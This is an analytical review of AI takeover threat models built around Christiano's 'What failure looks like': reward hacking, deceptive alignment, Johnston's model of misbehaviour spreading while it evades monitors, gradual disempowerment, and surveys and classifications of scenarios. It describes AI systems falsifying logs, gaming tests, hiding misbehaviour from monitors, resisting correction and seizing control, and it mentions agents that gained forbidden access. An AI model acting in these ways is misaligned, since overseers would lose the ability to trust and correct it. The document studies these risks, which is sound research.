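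So the same AI systems, with the same goals, could produce a whimper if society gives in and a bang if it resists. This counts against Clarke's version of the alternative endings, in which the outcome depends on the goals the systems have learned. It also means a peaceful decline would be poor evidence that the systems are harmless, because people may never have tested how they respond to opposition.

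Christiano returned to both motives in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a workshop talk published online by FAR AI, an AI safety organisation. He now called them by their technical names, reward hacking and deceptive alignment, and treated them as two reasons AI systems might want to take over.

Christiano arranged reward hacking on a range from mild to severe. An AI might flatter the person who rates it, write code that passes a test without working, or falsify the logs that would reveal an error. At the far end, AI systems collectively disempower humanity so that nobody can ever correct their ratings. He didn't expect to see AI systems move steadily along this range. A system that cheats in a way people can later detect gets a bad rating, so by its own standards, anything short of complete success is a mistake.

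During training, penalties for detected cheating may teach a system to stop cheating, or to cheat only where people can't find out and respond. Christiano didn't know which was more likely. In both cases, developers would see cheating become rare.

This explains how a long Part I could end abruptly even if no AI system had a hidden goal of the kind described in Part II. He had made a similar point to Filan about an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If an employer keeps discovering frauds a week late, judging the employee on a month's results will stop them. Judging on three years' results will stop frauds that take longer to discover. Each extension solves every problem anyone has observed, and leaves only frauds that are larger or slower than any seen before.

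Christiano also included both kinds of system in Part II's collapse. One of the systems he imagined joining in simply wants to grab its own reward channel, which is the motive from Part I.

In the earlier example of eight systems that gain only by defecting together, each system needs enough partners, whatever those partners want. Systems that want paperclips and systems that want perfect ratings could therefore reach the threshold together when there are too few of either kind to reach it alone.

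Christiano said in the talk that the two motives were connected, and that having both made things more plausible than having only one. These statements are in slight tension, because a connection makes it less likely that at least one motive becomes a serious problem, but more likely that both do, which would be worse. Suppose each motive has a 20 percent chance of becoming a serious problem. If the chances are independent, there is a 36 percent chance of at least one problem and a 4 percent chance of both. If the problems always occur together, both chances are 20 percent.

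He described his conclusions as speculative, with probabilities in the tens of percent. He expected that if these problems were real, researchers could probably demonstrate them fairly convincingly in the laboratory. But he worried that people would need some imagination to connect a model that disables a server with one that helps to take over a country. They might instead train the model not to disable servers, and it could learn that any future misbehaviour has to be on a larger scale.

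### When is the loss of control gradual?

In David Johnston's EleutherAI model, tempo depends on rates. The model describes the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. Some of this labour is cooperative and helps people oversee future systems. The rest is uncooperative, meaning that good enough later audits would flag it as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce more uncooperative labour.

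Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which Johnston calls leakage. Uncooperative work also leads to more uncooperative work. People and cooperative AI build up methods of detecting and fixing misbehaviour, while new forms of automation and deliberate evasion create more ways to escape detection. If *m* is the stock of detection methods and *e* the stock of ways to escape them, monitors observe a fraction *m* ÷ (*m* + *e*) of all misbehaviour.

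Johnston says that the model includes both of Christiano's dynamics. Part I appears as the growing difficulty of monitoring complicated AI work, and Part II as misbehaviour that spreads itself. The model follows the uncooperative share of AI labour, *q*, with the equation

d*q*/dσ = γ(*f* − *q*).

Here *f* is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, γ is the speed at which new systems replace old ones, and σ rises by one whenever total AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. The uncooperative share of all AI labour always moves towards *f*.

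On Johnston's central estimates, *q* starts at 5 percent and eventually settles at about 25 percent. It passes 10 percent, his threshold for high risk, when AI contributes ten times as much labour as human developers, roughly 1.4 years after their contributions are equal. No single moment decides the outcome, and he concludes that failure is generally smooth but "not necessarily slow".

The equations show why the uncooperative share settles at 25 percent. Out of 100 units of new labour, the uncooperative quarter produces 25 uncooperative units. The cooperative three-quarters add nearly 5 more, because 6.2 percent of their output is uncooperative. Existing fixes catch about 19 percent of these 30 units, leaving 24. Some of the caught work is lost and some becomes cooperative, so 96 units remain in all, and 24 out of 96 is again 25 percent.

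Within the model, Christiano's two dynamics reinforce each other, and each contributes to that figure. Johnston found that the share would stay near 5 percent if uncooperative work could not reproduce itself. If it could, but monitoring remained as good as it is today, the same equations give about 16 percent. The remaining rise to 25 percent occurs because monitoring gets worse as uncooperative work becomes more common.

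Loss of control is smooth because Johnston keeps the rates constant, but a sudden jump in leakage would make it abrupt. If leakage rose from 6.2 to 90 percent when the share had reached 25 percent, about 85 percent of new labour would immediately be uncooperative, by the same arithmetic. Johnston used a 90 percent rate to represent *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one generation of AI is much more hostile to oversight than the last.

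In Johnston's model, the speed of AI progress changes only how quickly the world moves along the path, not the path itself. A loss of control that looks gradual relative to AI growth could therefore seem sudden to a parliament. Johnston also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain estimates. Among the runs that ended with an uncooperative share above 20 percent, the fastest quarter reached that level within about five months of AI labour matching human labour, while the slowest quarter took more than three years.

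These dates deserve little weight. Johnston treats all observed misbehaviour as if it could spread itself, though very little of it can do so today. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would be around 1.5 percent. He has no strong evidence for several other important rates and doesn't put much weight on the results as predictions.

The model also can't produce the collapse in Part II. It leaves out attacks by uncooperative systems on cooperative ones, and no system in it changes its behaviour in response to a takeover becoming possible. Johnston considers it reliable only while the uncooperative share is small. Its smooth results show that the two processes can combine, quickly or slowly, without a sudden defection, but given what the model leaves out, they aren't evidence against one.

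A sudden jump in misbehaviour tends to be easier to notice than a gradual rise, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding. Until they do, monitors see a burst of misbehaviour. In a gradual failure, evasion can grow along with the misbehaviour, so the observed rate may hardly change.

### What each reading predicts

If the parts are successive stages, a long period of unreliable measurements should come before any sudden loss of control. Institutions that people still understand would then protect against Part II as well as Part I. A takeover in a country whose officials could still check what their AI systems were doing would be strong evidence against this reading. So would a takeover that began and ended inside one AI laboratory, which Christiano thought possible if progress was fast enough.

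The alternative-endings reading implies that preventing one part would do little to prevent the other. Developers who prevented hidden goals would still face the slow decline of Part I, but they could expect it to remain slow. Christiano's 2021 story challenges this prediction most, because the systems in it have no hidden goals and still seize control by force. The reading could still hold if such systems left people alone as long as no one interfered with their scores.

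If the two parts are concurrent processes, they should rise and fall together. Models that have learned to cheat on tests should also be more likely to evade monitoring in work unrelated to tests. Influence-seeking should be most common where people are least able to check results. Halving the rate of accidental misbehaviour should also reduce self-spreading misbehaviour. This happens in Johnston's model, where that change alone keeps the uncooperative share below 10 percent.

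If there is only one underlying problem, investigators should often be unable to tell which part an incident belongs to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a plausible example, since they gained forbidden access in pursuit of a score. In that case, suppressing one symptom will also often produce another. For example, developers who penalise every false report they catch should sometimes end up training a system to prevent them from detecting later ones.

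## Can slow erosion be a catastrophe without power-seeking AI?

Part I is a catastrophe in its own right only if people can't undo it. Suppose a city discovers that it has spent ten years using an AI system to chase false crime figures. It has wasted money and failed many victims, but it can replace the system and do better. Researchers reserve "existential catastrophe" for extinction and for losses humanity can never recover from, so something has to prevent recovery. In Part II, influence-seeking systems prevent it. If nothing else could prevent it in Part I, then chasing bad proxies is one more route to an AI takeover, and stopping AI from seeking power would prevent the worst outcomes of both parts.

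### Five ways to get stuck

Christiano said little about why people would fail to recover in Part I. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, tried to fill the gap with five mechanisms that could lead to lock-in:

- Collective action problems: a company or police force that gives up proxy-chasing AI falls behind those that keep it, even if all of them would do better by stopping together.
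- Regulatory capture: people who profit from these systems lobby against limits on them.
- Genuine ambiguity: the figures look good, so critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
- Dependency: society can no longer function without the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
- Opposition: the AI systems themselves resist correction.

The first three delay a repair, and Clarke relied on the last two to make the delay permanent. Dependency on AI might resemble our dependency on electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would probably modify the grid and look for mistakes in the research, but they would be unlikely to stop using it. With AI, they might also have closed most medical and law schools by the time they wanted human doctors and lawyers back.

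How far AI could oppose a repair depends on how general it is. An AI police service that minimises the complaints it receives by the end of each day would gain nothing from a long campaign to persuade people that complaining is pointless. It might still give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could cut funding for research into better goals, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the post, doubted that people would use only the safer, narrower kind, because companies and governments have so much to gain from AI that can make long-term plans.

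Clarke then looked for these mechanisms in history.

| Precedent | Mechanisms at work | What made it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Collective action, regulatory capture, ambiguity | Physical changes to the climate |
| Agricultural revolution | Collective action, dependency | Larger populations and lost foraging skills |
| Colonisation of New Zealand | Collective action, ambiguity, opposition | British land ownership, confiscation and war |

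In the climate case, power companies that burn fossil fuels outcompete those that don't, and five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union in the decade from 2010. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. But farming communities outnumbered foragers and displaced them, and after some generations the farmers couldn't have fed themselves any other way.

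New Zealand is the closest match. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and tribes without guns risked being destroyed by tribes that had them. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for around NZ$225,000 in today's money. They later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Rohin Shah, who considered dependency and opposition the most important factors, thought this was very similar to how he would expect Part I to happen.

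The precedents show that the mechanisms are real, but they are weaker evidence that erosion can be permanent without anyone seeking power. Physical processes lock in the damage to the climate. The Māori lost control to people who wanted their land and fought for it. Farming is the best example of lock-in without power-seeking, since crops have no goals, but farming societies did use military strength against foragers, and the farmers' descendants eventually escaped much of the ill health. Clarke also suggested looking for cases where the mechanisms didn't lock anything in. The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals under the 1987 Montreal Protocol seems to be one.

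People also recover from bad proxies when they can find out what happened. Clarke described CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80 percent, but officers told interviewers the real drop was about 40 percent. Clarke feared that AI would be harder to question than those officers. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a machine-learning system more easily than a human brain. Another commenter, Ofer, thought it was still easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

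### Mau's two tests

In a later discussion of Part I, a commenter called Mau argued that none of the five mechanisms would plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI without the AI seeking power.

Opposition clearly fails as a case without power-seeking, because an AI that fights off correction is seeking power. Regulatory capture raises the worry that the companies controlling AI have bad values, and AI that did what they wanted wouldn't help. Collective action problems and ambiguity can delay a repair, but Mau saw no reason for them to be much worse in several hundred years than they are now.

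Mau answered that dependency explains why people might be stuck with AI, but not why they would be stuck with *misaligned* AI. Social media would be very hard to ban, but it is much easier to change. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm originally maximised clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback. A society that can't live without its AI systems can still retrain them, as long as people can identify the problem and the systems don't resist.

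Christiano agreed. He considered catastrophic versions of Part I a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". Without it, he thought, bad proxies might still make AI less helpful with problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance. He considered this a missed opportunity, like failures of the education system, and not an existential risk in itself.

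This is a large concession about whether Part I can be a catastrophe by itself. It fits the story Christiano told in 2021, in which systems that pursue only good reports end up seizing the sensors. In his view, the failure in Part I can lead to power-seeking, but it becomes permanent only if AI systems do seek power.

Mau's argument has two weak points. YouTube's managers could see that clicks were a poor measure, whereas Part I is about people losing the ability to see when a measure is poor. Mau also assumes that people will still be able to act together about as well as they can today, which may be false if AI takes away their bargaining power.

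### Deception without a schemer

The alignment researcher John Wentworth came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Christiano. He was responding to researchers at DeepMind, whose 2022 classification of AI risks gave a central place to systems that deliberately deceive people to gain power. Wentworth thought Part I was a more plausible picture of what happens by default, because people may give high ratings to a false impression, so training on human feedback directly favours deception even if the system doesn't plan to deceive.

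He compared this to how people usually mislead each other. They first deceive themselves by seeing their own actions in a flattering light, and then describe them that way. An AI could have similar habits, and someone who searched it for thoughts about deceiving humans might find none.

Wentworth also argued that a story with fewer assumptions deserves more probability. That holds for a story that covers disasters both with and without scheming, which must be at least as likely as one that covers only disasters with scheming. But disasters without scheming could still be rare. One of the DeepMind authors, speaking personally, guessed that catastrophes from misalignment were 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not, which would mean that only about 5 percent happen without it.

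The author started from the fact that people can switch an early AI off. If it never thinks about deceiving them, it will openly ask for their help with plans they dislike, and they will stop it. AI that can think about deception should arrive well before AI powerful enough to wipe people out without considering them at all. The author also thought that scheming could be useful to researchers, because if a system knows it is doing something its designers didn't intend, they can try to extract that knowledge.

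Wentworth replied that disempowering humanity might not take very much ability. For deception, the author required only that the system at some point compute a reason to prefer the deceptive action, not anything like conscious plotting. Wentworth basically accepted this, though he noted that a good rule of thumb can keep a system from ever considering the honest option.

Another participant asked how a habit of deceiving users could endanger humanity if the AI had no intention of taking over. Wentworth pointed to economic selection. Companies will let AI run large parts of the world because it is profitable. Systems that deceive people in ways that bring power, whether or not they intend to, will tend to earn more, so they will become more common.

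In a hypothetical example, AI systems that hide customers' complaints run 10 percent of all business, and their business grows by 20 percent each quarter relative to the rest. After three years they run half of all business, although none of them has planned anything. If auditors also shut down a fifth of these systems every quarter, their share falls to about 6 percent. Selection can therefore favour deception or eliminate it, depending on whether people can detect it.

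The example doesn't show what happens when people try to shut the deceptive systems down. Systems that spread by hiding complaints may be bad at resisting shutdown. But selection could favour resistance too, since companies that survive regulators outlast companies that don't. The surviving systems would then gain and keep power, even if none of them had power as its goal. Wentworth's argument removes the scheming from Part I, but the version that ends in catastrophe still seems to involve power-seeking.

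### Losing influence to obedient machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that people could permanently lose control without any coordinated power-seeking by AI, even if each system does what its designers intend.

Their argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another, which the authors think matters more, is that these systems need human labour and thought to work at all. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

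In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP. A café makes the coffee people like because they can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they have jobs. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many human necessities become hard to afford.

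States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and tax collectors depend on most people paying willingly. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Automated police would not refuse orders, and they might predict protests well enough to prevent them.

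Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. AI could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The paper acknowledges that Sydney has done little harm.

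These institutions might fail to correct each other. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But it would then no longer need its citizens' taxes, which are one of its main reasons to listen to them, and they would depend on its goodwill for their income.

Aligning individual systems may therefore not be enough. For example, a company's AI raises its profits and a ministry's AI makes the ministry more efficient, both as intended. Both replace people, and neither does anything its operators object to. Organisations that hold back from replacing people lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason people have to get around it.

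The thesis is a possible answer to Mau, who saw no reason why collective action should become much harder. Today, people who want reform can strike, resign or refuse orders. If no one needs their work, organising will be as difficult as before, and they will have much less bargaining power.

### How close is this to Part I?

Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's essay for the point that AI labour may be too fast and complex for people to oversee. They also present him as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, which is a little odd because the passage they quote ends with "sudden breakdowns". Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, complained that people treat the thesis as if it were Christiano's story about influence-seeking. That story is Part II of the essay, and the thesis is closer to Part I.

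| | Part I | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the problem | Some goals are easier to measure than others | Institutions serve people largely because they need them |
| Intent alignment | Not solved | Possibly solved for each system |
| What the AI pursues | Proxies such as reported crime | Whatever its company or government wants |
| Why things look good | AI optimises the indicators | The economy really may be growing |
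| What blocks a repair | AI systems oppose reform | People lack the leverage to demand it |

A perfect measure of crime would solve the city's problem in Part I. In the newer thesis, a city's government could have accurate figures and obedient AI and still stop caring what residents want, because it no longer needs their work or taxes.

The two accounts are harder to separate in practice. Kulveit has said that AI is aligned enough for his argument if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. A commenter asked whether the AI in Part I, or in Christiano's 2021 story, would be substantially less aligned than that. That AI would probably do what its developer approves of, since it is very good at winning approval. It would not do what the developer wants, but developers might not find out for a long time.

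### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepted much of this picture but not its conclusion. He argued that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave some humans in charge.

Even if human wages disappear, somebody still owns the machines, and if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can copy them, so competition should push their pay down towards the cost of running them and leave them little to save. Governments could also tax what they earned.

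Many people might end up with very little influence in this world, but Davidson couldn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would lose theirs. They would be few enough to make a deal, and aligned AI could warn them of what was coming. He guessed that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

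In reply, Kulveit distinguished formal power from real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King now has little say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Owners of capital likewise depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Kulveit expected a government's AI to be aligned with the government as an institution, while its human leaders approved decisions they no longer made.

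Another commenter thought the royal example supported the opposite view, because kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, the American colonies won independence by war, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully only after all this. This seems right, and it makes the monarchy a poor example of influence being lost without resistance. The commenter saw a closer parallel in the aristocrats who read Voltaire and sincerely came to favour giving up some of their power, since AI that writes most of what people read might persuade people to do the same.

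Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) gives a clearer account of what owners might lose. Ngo roughly defines autonomy as the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue their plans without relying on others, even when those others are hostile. A shareholder whose AI manager earns her a fortune has little autonomy if she couldn't replace the manager or defend her property. Ngo argues that the short-term gains from efficiency are easy to count, while economic frameworks struggle to capture the longer-term benefits of autonomy. If so, human control is one of the hard-to-measure goals that people neglect in Part I.

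In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one commenter said that mainstream economists had already absorbed many of these ideas, and that the criticism applies better to the economics of the 1960s. Another found the essay persuasive but wasn't sure what it had persuaded them of. The essay helps explain why people might trade away their autonomy, but people can sometimes reverse a bad trade.

Rentier states are probably the best evidence on this question, and they favour Davidson's view. Oil money can free a government from depending on its citizens, but human rulers usually still control the government. So rentier states give more reason to fear concentrated power than to fear that every human will lose control. Concentrated power could be terrible for everyone but the rulers, and could last a very long time if AI kept them in place. But this would be power-seeking by people, which is mostly outside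 the subject of Christiano's essay.

### A case with misaligned AI that doesn't seek power

Davidson then made the strongest case he could for the other side, and found it more persuasive than he expected. He imagined around 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. The AI has no goal of taking over, but it is persistently somewhat misaligned. To keep up with their rivals, people have to use systems that give them a small benefit and divert more than 99 percent of the resources to ends worthless to humans.

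People could see this happening, but many would deny it or adopt an ideology that excuses it. Companies would stop offering AI that tells the truth about it, because such AI makes them look bad. Rival countries would fail to reach a deal because neither would give the other's AI enough access to its systems to establish trust. Davidson compared this to Christiano's "going out with a whimper", perhaps with somewhat better alignment. He thought the scenario was coherent but unlikely.

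Davidson doubted that AI could stay half-aligned for long. Like Carl Shulman in 2019, he thought people could use decently aligned AI to improve alignment further, with millions of AI researchers thinking far faster than humans. That still depends on people being able to tell whether the research is any good. If the AIs deliberately sabotaged it, the failure would again involve power-seeking AI. Davidson also noted that people have time to study a slow problem as it develops, and an enormous incentive to solve it if everyone is about to lose.

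A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* was less confident that powerful people would act in time. Some might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes full control of what they own. Anyone who refused might fall so far behind in the meantime that they had no influence later. The co-author also expected safer AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competitors would rely on misaligned AI even if they knew how to align it.

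The AI in Davidson's case diverts 99 percent of the world's resources, but it doesn't seek power in the sense that it makes no effort to stop people from correcting it. People could still take the resources back if enough of them agreed to, but their disagreement with one another prevents this. That disagreement could last for a very long time, but Davidson's case doesn't show why it would have to last forever.

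### Would people let it happen?

The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen found both Christiano's essay and the disempowerment thesis hand-wavy. He couldn't see clear steps from a world with many strong AI systems to humanity losing control. He thought AI might be better than people at managing complexity and might help them coordinate, and that inequality could grow without humanity as a whole losing its influence. He asked for a list of the critical factors, so that people could track them with something like a test of how wise the average AI service is. He also suggested having AI forecast the results of a broad instruction before carrying it out.

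One commenter replied that the world has already gone haywire, since ordinary people spend much of their lives dealing with procedures that no one really controls. Gooen answered that global wealth is about $454 trillion and that most measures of human flourishing seem to be rising. The commenter thought that people's sense of hope and agency had declined, but admitted that decades of looking had turned up no satisfactory measure of this. Their exchange illustrates the ambiguity in Part I, because agency is harder to measure than wealth.

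Gooen's complaint still seems fair. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they don't say where the tipping points are. That makes it hard to tell how much influence people can lose before they can no longer get it back.

Kulveit had noticed a different pattern in his critics' replies. When he argued that people would lose economic power, they replied that the state would redistribute wealth. When he argued that the state would lose interest in its citizens, they appealed to democratic culture, and when he doubted culture, they went back to economics or government. He called this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable, but all three systems are losing their need for people at the same time. This is a good reply to someone who relies on taxes without explaining why the state would keep collecting them for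 the public's benefit.

Some critics expected aligned future AI to solve the problem. Kulveit answered that a powerful company or government would probably have built that AI, so it would not faithfully represent ordinary individuals. Much of his post is about why clever people avoid his argument, and he calls it a subjective account that his co-authors don't necessarily share. His explanation is weak evidence for the thesis, since people can have bad reasons for avoiding an argument that is in fact wrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that humans are usually short-sighted but sometimes act against their immediate incentives.

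Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this last objection at length. He argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. People also react to what they expect. For example, bank customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore lead to major conflict well before AI has replaced anyone.

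Jedlička shows that people are likely to resist, which is a useful correction to any forecast of smooth decline. But he doesn't show that they would succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail, such as automated surveillance. If the AI systems accept correction, people who resist would mainly have to defeat those who benefit from the systems. If the systems themselves seek power, resistance could bring on the violent conflict that Christiano described to Daniel Filan.

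### The premise that divides them

The two sides disagree mainly about whether formal authority still works once nobody needs the people who hold it. Mau and Davidson think an owner or official with obedient AI can give an order and expect the AI to carry it out. Kulveit thinks such orders work today largely because institutions depend on people, and that obedient AI will end up obeying the institution.

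Suppose the shareholders of a fully automated company vote to withdraw a profitable product that harms the public. If the AI managers withdraw it, the damage was reversible. But managers whose job is to protect the company might delay the vote, challenge it in court and lobby for a law that limits shareholders' rights. Mau would presumably call this AI opposition, and so power-seeking. Kulveit could say the managers are aligned AIs serving the company that deployed them.

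Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as power-seeking. Under either description, something resists the shareholders, and without such resistance none of these arguments shows why people could never recover. The factual question is whether AI that serves an institution would put the institution's survival above the instructions of the people legally in charge of it. People could begin to test this now, while they can still overrule an AI that does so.

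## How did the classifications of 2021 and 2022 turn the two parts into categories?

By 2020, AI safety researchers had several rival accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe, but nobody knew which ones the field found most plausible. That August, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 of them (56 percent) replied. Their 2021 summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, lists Part I and Part II as separate answers to the same question.

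The respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each scenario had happened. On average they gave 18 percent to Part I, 16 percent to Part II, and 16 percent to a single hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over. War and deliberate misuse together got 26 percent, and everything else 25 percent.

The organisers described Part II as a scenario in which people accidentally train AIs to seek influence, and those AIs leave humans extinct or permanently without any influence. In Part I, AIs pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose *some* influence. To keep the categories separate, the organisers excluded from Part I any case in which Part II or the superintelligence scenario also occurred, so a respondent who expected the two parts to happen together had to count that as Part II. The categories also had no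 obvious place for AIs that pursue only good reports and end up seizing the sensors, as in the story Christiano told in April 2021.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, later cited the survey's respondents as narrowly rating Part I the most plausible threat. Its two-point lead could easily be chance, since there were 75 respondents and their answers about the superintelligence scenario were 13 points away from the mean on average. The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent. The lead is therefore too small to need an explanation, though one of Nanda's readers suspected that people favour Part I because it looks more like normal life.

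Respondents disagreed a lot, although the averages were similar. Every scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three of the options. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die).

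The 26 percent figure for war and misuse is doubtful. According to the organisers' summary, each of the five named scenarios averaged between 15 and 18 percent, which would put war and misuse together at 30 percent or more. The 26 percent comes from a later breakdown and may be what remained after subtracting the other answers from 100. One of the organisers warned readers to treat the results with caution, especially because the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive.

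All these percentages are conditional on a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post from August 2021, reports that the respondents' median estimate of an AI catastrophe was about 10 percent. Someone who gave that estimate and put 18 percent on Part I would see a 1.8 percent chance of that kind of existential catastrophe. The post also notes that the respondents had already made AI risk their career. Those who worked on policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and those who worked on technology about technical failures.

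*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that data was still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. So the 2021 figures remain of some interest, but they record what one community thought before most of the events and stories that now shape the debate.

### Both parts become slow

In September 2021 Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover. They defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition doesn't require anyone to seize control, so Part I counts as a takeover.

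"Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios" (2021) tells the stories apart with three variables. The first is speed, meaning whether AI abilities suddenly jump far beyond what past progress would suggest. The second is whether one system takes over or many do, and the third is what kind of misalignment causes the takeover.

Both parts of *What failure looks like* were classified as slow and as involving many systems. "Slow" describes how AI abilities grow, so Part II counts as slow even though people lose control in a sudden collapse. Clarke and Martin's fast scenarios include the "brain in a box", the single sudden superintelligence that Christiano had argued against.

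Clarke and Martin separated the two parts only by the kind of misalignment, classifying Part I as outer misalignment and Part II as inner misalignment. They gave avoiding shutdown as an example of the unrelated goals that systems in Part II might learn. They thought all seven stories involved highly agentic and generally capable AI, so they did not separate the parts by agency.

Clarke and Martin still recorded when each takeover becomes irreversible, but only as a secondary variable. Part I has no definite point of no return, while Part II has one during a war, disaster or cyberattack. Their classification therefore kept the contrast between whimper and bang, but no longer used it to define the categories.

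### The sensory window

Clarke and Martin also ranked the slow scenarios by how badly misaligned the systems are. They treated all the human feedback and statistics used to train each system as its "sensory window" on the world. Training favours systems that make the world look good through this window.

A city that scores its police AI only on crime reports is judging it on very little information, and each extra measure makes the results harder to fake. A sufficiently capable system will eventually find it easier to control the measurements than to prevent crime, but adding measures delays this because controlling them all takes more ability.

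Clarke and Martin rank Part I first, as the scenario that gives people the best view of what is happening. Christiano's 2021 story is second, because that view is easier to fake. Andrew Critch's Production Web, in which companies train AI simply to produce as much as possible, is third. Part II is last because its systems try to make things look good only to keep people from interfering.

Clarke and Martin used this order to predict whether humans would survive. They gave perhaps an even chance that AI would leave some humans alone in Part I, because so much would be visible that killing everyone would be hard to hide. They considered survival much less likely in Christiano's 2021 story, and extinction the only likely outcome of the Production Web.

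They expected the point of no return to come later in Part I than in the other slow scenarios, and earliest in Part II. A system with an unrelated goal needs less ability because it only has to be able to stop people from taking control back, whereas a system whose goal is good reports has to be able to take control without spoiling the reports.

They also predicted fewer and milder warning shots in Part I than in the 2021 story or the Production Web. If a type of accident doesn't show up in the window, training doesn't penalise it, so systems with poor windows will cause more accidents. People may learn about these accidents in some other way, for instance when someone discovers that a factory's accounts are false. This assumes that companies start using the systems before the systems are clever enough to realise that an accident might get them shut down.

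Part II is harder to predict because, as Martin noted, there would be hardly any warning shots if misaligned systems learned early to bide their time.

The window is useful for thinking about these differences, but the ranking has two problems. Part I's place at the top doesn't fit Christiano's own examples, since reported crime and company profits are narrow measures. Clarke and Martin seem to have inferred that the measures must have been rich because the world still looks good at the end. Christiano's remark to Carl Shulman that realistic failures would be near misses gives them some support. But a world with better measures than those in Part I's examples is a different scenario, and the even chance of survival applies only to that scenario.

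Part II also doesn't really belong on the same scale. The other entries in the ranking differ in how good the training objective is, but Clarke and Martin accepted that the objective in Part II might be perfectly good. Part II's systems end up with a different goal anyway, so a better window would not necessarily help.

The classifications kept one connection between the parts. If people patch bad objectives without solving the underlying problem, they gain time to build more powerful systems, and systems with hidden goals have more time to appear. A fairly competent response to Part I could therefore lead to Part II.

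In the first version of their comparison, Clarke and Martin described Part II as a scenario that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had elaborated in his report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Rohin Shah objected that the report's analysis applied to all seven stories. Martin agreed that it reached beyond Part II, but thought it excluded very fast takeoffs. Carlsmith then confirmed that he had meant it to cover basically all of the stories, whether they involved inner or outer misalignment, one system or many, and a fast or slow takeoff. He required only that misaligned systems end up seeking power and that this lead to an existential catastrophe.

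On Carlsmith's account, power-seeking can come from either kind of misalignment, so it is not what distinguishes Part II.

### The Production Web

Critch told the Production Web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Soon the software can replace them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, in materials, construction and precision manufacturing, until they can operate without any company outside their network.

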